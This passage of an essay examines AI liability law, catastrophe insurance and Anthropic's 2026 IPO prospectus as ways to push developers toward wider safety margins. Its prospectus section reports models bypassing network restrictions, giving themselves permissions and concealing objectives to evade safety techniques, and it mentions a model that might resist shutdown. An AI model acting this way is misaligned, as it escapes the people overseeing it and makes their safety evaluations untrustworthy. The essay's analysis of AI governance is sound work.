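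American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislators are more likely than courts to adopt his proposal, and they could also announce the rule before the first accident. They might make awards more predictable by fixing a multiple in advance, but a multiple of ten would account for only a tenth of the catastrophic risk in this example.

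Weil concedes that his scheme would deter little if executives expected few small accidents before a large one. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. If it cut the chance of the $100 million accident to 0.1%, its expected punitive damages would fall from $100 million to $10 million, unless the court noticed and raised the award tenfold. Weil therefore wants the formula to depend heavily on how closely the two risks move together.

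Large damages awards would also give developers a stronger reason not to look for near misses, a problem that has already come up in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Reducing the award when a developer reports promptly would help.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung expect tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, to serve mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem, that developers create risks for others without paying for them. It does not require an official to know the right safeguard in advance. But someone still has to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, and a judge or jury is not obviously better placed to do that than a specialised regulator.

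### What counts as reasonable care

Existing law may already demand more than AI companies assume. In 1932, an American court held that the operator of a tugboat had been careless because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugs did not carry one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use the case in *Catastrophic Liability* to argue that a company cannot excuse a thin safety margin by showing that its competitors' margins are just as thin. If courts agreed, AI companies could be held liable even if safety margins had shrunk across the whole industry.

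A court needs some other standard, and Kierans and colleagues suggest the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is voluntary, but a court can treat it as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do. A companion document recommends having a plan to stop developing or deploying a system whose risk is unacceptable. Kierans and colleagues think that companies without such a plan may already be breaching their duty of care, especially if they have publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and promised to follow the standard.

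The argument is plausible, but a judge could decide that following a voluntary suggestion goes beyond what reasonable care requires. The argument is easier to make when a company already had a safeguard and did not use it. For example, a claimant could compare the monitor missing from OpenAI's hacking test with the missing radio. Strict liability matters more for dangers that nobody yet knows how to prevent, because a claimant cannot point to a neglected precaution.

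Kierans and colleagues want developers to record how they weigh risks against other goals, and why. Those records would help a court tell a considered decision from a careless one. They would also help claimants, so a company's lawyers might advise its staff to write less down. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have given people harmed by high-risk AI systems access to some of this documentation.

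Kierans and colleagues propose capping certified developers' liability to encourage good records. They base the cap on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the maximum insurance available to it. They also cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of governance could reduce a nuclear operator's legal exposure and make insurance easier to get.

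A cap on liability would create the judgment-proof problem by law, because even a company able to pay for all the harm it caused would not have to. Certification would then have to ensure the caution that liability no longer encouraged, and it can fail to do so, as it did when regulators certified Boeing's 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes.

### How insurers can reward safeguards

An insurer can charge for a risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer wants cover for an accident that would cost $100 million and has a 2% chance of happening each year. The insurer needs to charge at least $2 million a year to cover its expected losses. If a better monitor halves the risk, the insurer can cut the premium by $1 million, so a developer that spends $500,000 a year on the monitor would still save $500,000. The insurer can also send engineers to check that the monitor is running, and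 can refuse to pay for accidents in tests that nobody monitored.

Insurance could help even when managers have sincerely misjudged the danger. In the earlier example, full liability did not change the decision of a manager who put a 2% risk of a $1 billion loss at 0.1%. An insurer that estimated the risk correctly would charge him $20 million whatever he believed.

This all works only if the insurer can see what the company does. If the premium is the same whether the monitor is on or off, an insured company can save $500,000 by switching it off. Shavell gives the example of an insurer that cannot tell how well a nuclear operator trains its staff. Similarly, an AI insurer could easily check whether a company had bought a monitor, but not whether tired staff were clearing its alerts without reading them.

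Companies that cannot pay for a disaster have less reason to insure against one. Shavell considers someone with $30,000 in assets who could be liable for $100,000. If he buys full cover, seven tenths of his premium pays for losses he would otherwise leave to others. Governments can make cover compulsory, as most do for drivers. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory cover tends to make people more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful otherwise.

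Weil would require AI developers to carry insurance, including before they train a model, and to carry more for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer could then stop a project by refusing to cover it, even if the developer's executives were certain it was safe.

### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

Insurers rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have an independent 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. The insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million, and a fund of $200 million would cover every claim in more than 99.8% of years. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, and a single flaw with a 1% yearly chance of appearing would cause each of them a $10 million loss. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but when the flaw appears, the claims total $10 billion and the fund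 can pay only 2% of that.

Insurers also have too few frontier developers to form a large pool, and too little history to set a reliable price. They can buy cover from one another, but that does not help much if the loss is larger than the whole industry can bear.

In 2026, many insurers were limiting their exposure to AI. A review of state filings found that by the middle of the year they had submitted 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some exclusions apply to claims for harm from AI output, while others extend to any claim "arising out of" it, which can include losses that have little to do with AI. Insurers have also begun to sell special AI policies. Some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others leave out systems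 that the customer cannot explain, so these terms would exclude much of the risk from a frontier model.

National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* explains that cyber insurance developed in a similar way. Older policies covered cyberattacks without mentioning them. Insurers then added exclusions, and a separate market grew to fill the gap. Cyber policies now cover some AI incidents but usually leave out physical injury. Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* reports that specialists told CNBC insurers might impose their own standards for supervising AI before governments do.

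These policies mostly concern businesses that use AI. There is less public evidence about how insurers treat developers, and no clear example of an insurer making a frontier developer widen its safety margin. Anthropic told investors in October that it might not be able to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. It added that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

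If that is right, a law requiring full cover for catastrophes would effectively ban frontier development. A government that wanted development to continue would have to require less cover, cap the liability or provide the insurance itself. A smaller requirement could still be useful, because an insurer with $5 billion at stake would have good reason to inspect the company.

### What Anthropic told investors

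Anthropic's warning about insurance appeared in the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, before first selling shares to the public. The document describes risks on 93 of its 335 pages (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). SpaceX, which also develops AI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks in its filing earlier that year (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. Readers can therefore infer little about Anthropic's safety margins from the length alone.

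Investors learn little about a developer's safety margin from many of the most quoted warnings, because a developer could truthfully publish them whether its margin was wide or thin. Anthropic, for example, says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that criminals could misuse its models, and that a model might resist being shut down. It also says that development could outpace its ability to evaluate and protect new models.

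Anthropic says people have observed models bypassing network restrictions and giving themselves permissions they did not have. Its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misbehaving model could weaken the work meant to catch it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's models have become better at bypassing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company says its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline as a result".

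In that last admission, Anthropic comes closest to saying that a safety margin is shrinking. The admission would be much more useful with numbers, such as how often the models deceived a test this year and last year. Anthropic doesn't say in any of these passages how long it tests a model, how much misbehaviour its monitors miss, or how much risk it would accept before holding a model back.

An earlier draft, which Reuters saw in September, had the same weakness. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the draft called safety work "resource-intensive" without saying how much Anthropic spent on it. Anthropic separately disclosed in September that safety had received about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. That figure is specific enough to compare with later ones, although a single week may not be typical.

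The prospectus may reveal more about incentives. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic tells investors that its core plan is to use AI to improve AI, that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and that it would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. But on the day the shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Investors cannot easily hold him to that, because he did not say how much confidence would be enough.

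### Investors and everyone else

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but omits the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would state who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. The gap he identifies is real, though he has a stake in this kind of reporting because he runs a register of AI harms.

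The case for relying on the prospectus is that a company takes a serious legal risk if it misleads investors there. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can be liable too, unless they checked the statements with reasonable care. Anthropic's public offering raised about $81 billion. If the filing contained such a statement and the shares later fell to half their original value, buyers could claim about $40 billion, less any part of the fall that had another cause. The penalties under California's SB 53 are far smaller.

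American courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by presenting something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. In 2021, an appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because, after discovering a serious privacy flaw, the company had told them that its risk factors had not materially changed. If Anthropic knew that a particular safeguard had failed badly, a general warning that safeguards might fail would be a weak defence.

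Liability discourages falsehoods more effectively than it encourages useful detail. A company can add a warning at almost no cost, but leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit, so the list of warnings grows. Companies also have a reason to avoid precise figures, which claimants could try to disprove. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. In November, a group of non-profits sued Anthropic and four other developers to stop them from building more advanced models, citing company leaders' remarks about the danger (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

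A voluntary system card usually contains more information about a particular model than a prospectus does, but the company is under less legal pressure to make it accurate. Legislators could require companies to disclose a few specific figures, such as testing time and the share of staged misbehaviour that monitors caught, and hold them liable for false ones.

### What a share price can show

Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly. The company priced them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. These prices don't establish that investors read the 93 pages of warnings and judged the danger to be small.

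The price cannot support that conclusion, because most of the warnings were already familiar and investors were also reacting to Anthropic's rapid growth, fears of an AI bubble and the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* says investors' doubts included whether Anthropic could keep growing and compete with cheaper open-source models.

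A share price does not reveal how likely investors think a disaster is. Suppose a company will pay shareholders $60 billion next year, and investors want a 10% return and expect the payments to grow by 6% a year. A standard formula divides the payment by the difference between the two rates, which values the company at $1.5 trillion. If investors also see a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless, the value falls to $1.2 trillion. But if they expect growth of 7% instead of 6%, it returns to $1.5 trillion. An outsider who sees only the price cannot tell whether investors are unworried about disaster, or are worried about it but expect faster growth.

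Even investors who estimated their own risk perfectly could ignore most of the harm, because they cannot lose more than they paid. In the extreme case of human extinction, thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically, so a buyer has no financial reason to pay less for either because of that risk.

A share price can still affect the people who set the safety margins. The founders sold about 23 million shares in the offering, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, but each founder is still worth over $20 billion. Bad news about safety or a delayed model could now cost them a great deal in a day, although they have pledged 80% of their shares to charity. Investors will usually hear about a delay sooner than about a thin safety margin.

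A contract that paid out only after a defined AI accident would put a clearer price on the risk. Investors already buy hurricane catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose some or all of their value if a storm meets stated conditions. The interest rate shows roughly how likely investors think such a storm is. An AI catastrophe bond would need a trigger that the developer could not hide or dispute, and no frontier developer seems to have issued such a bond.
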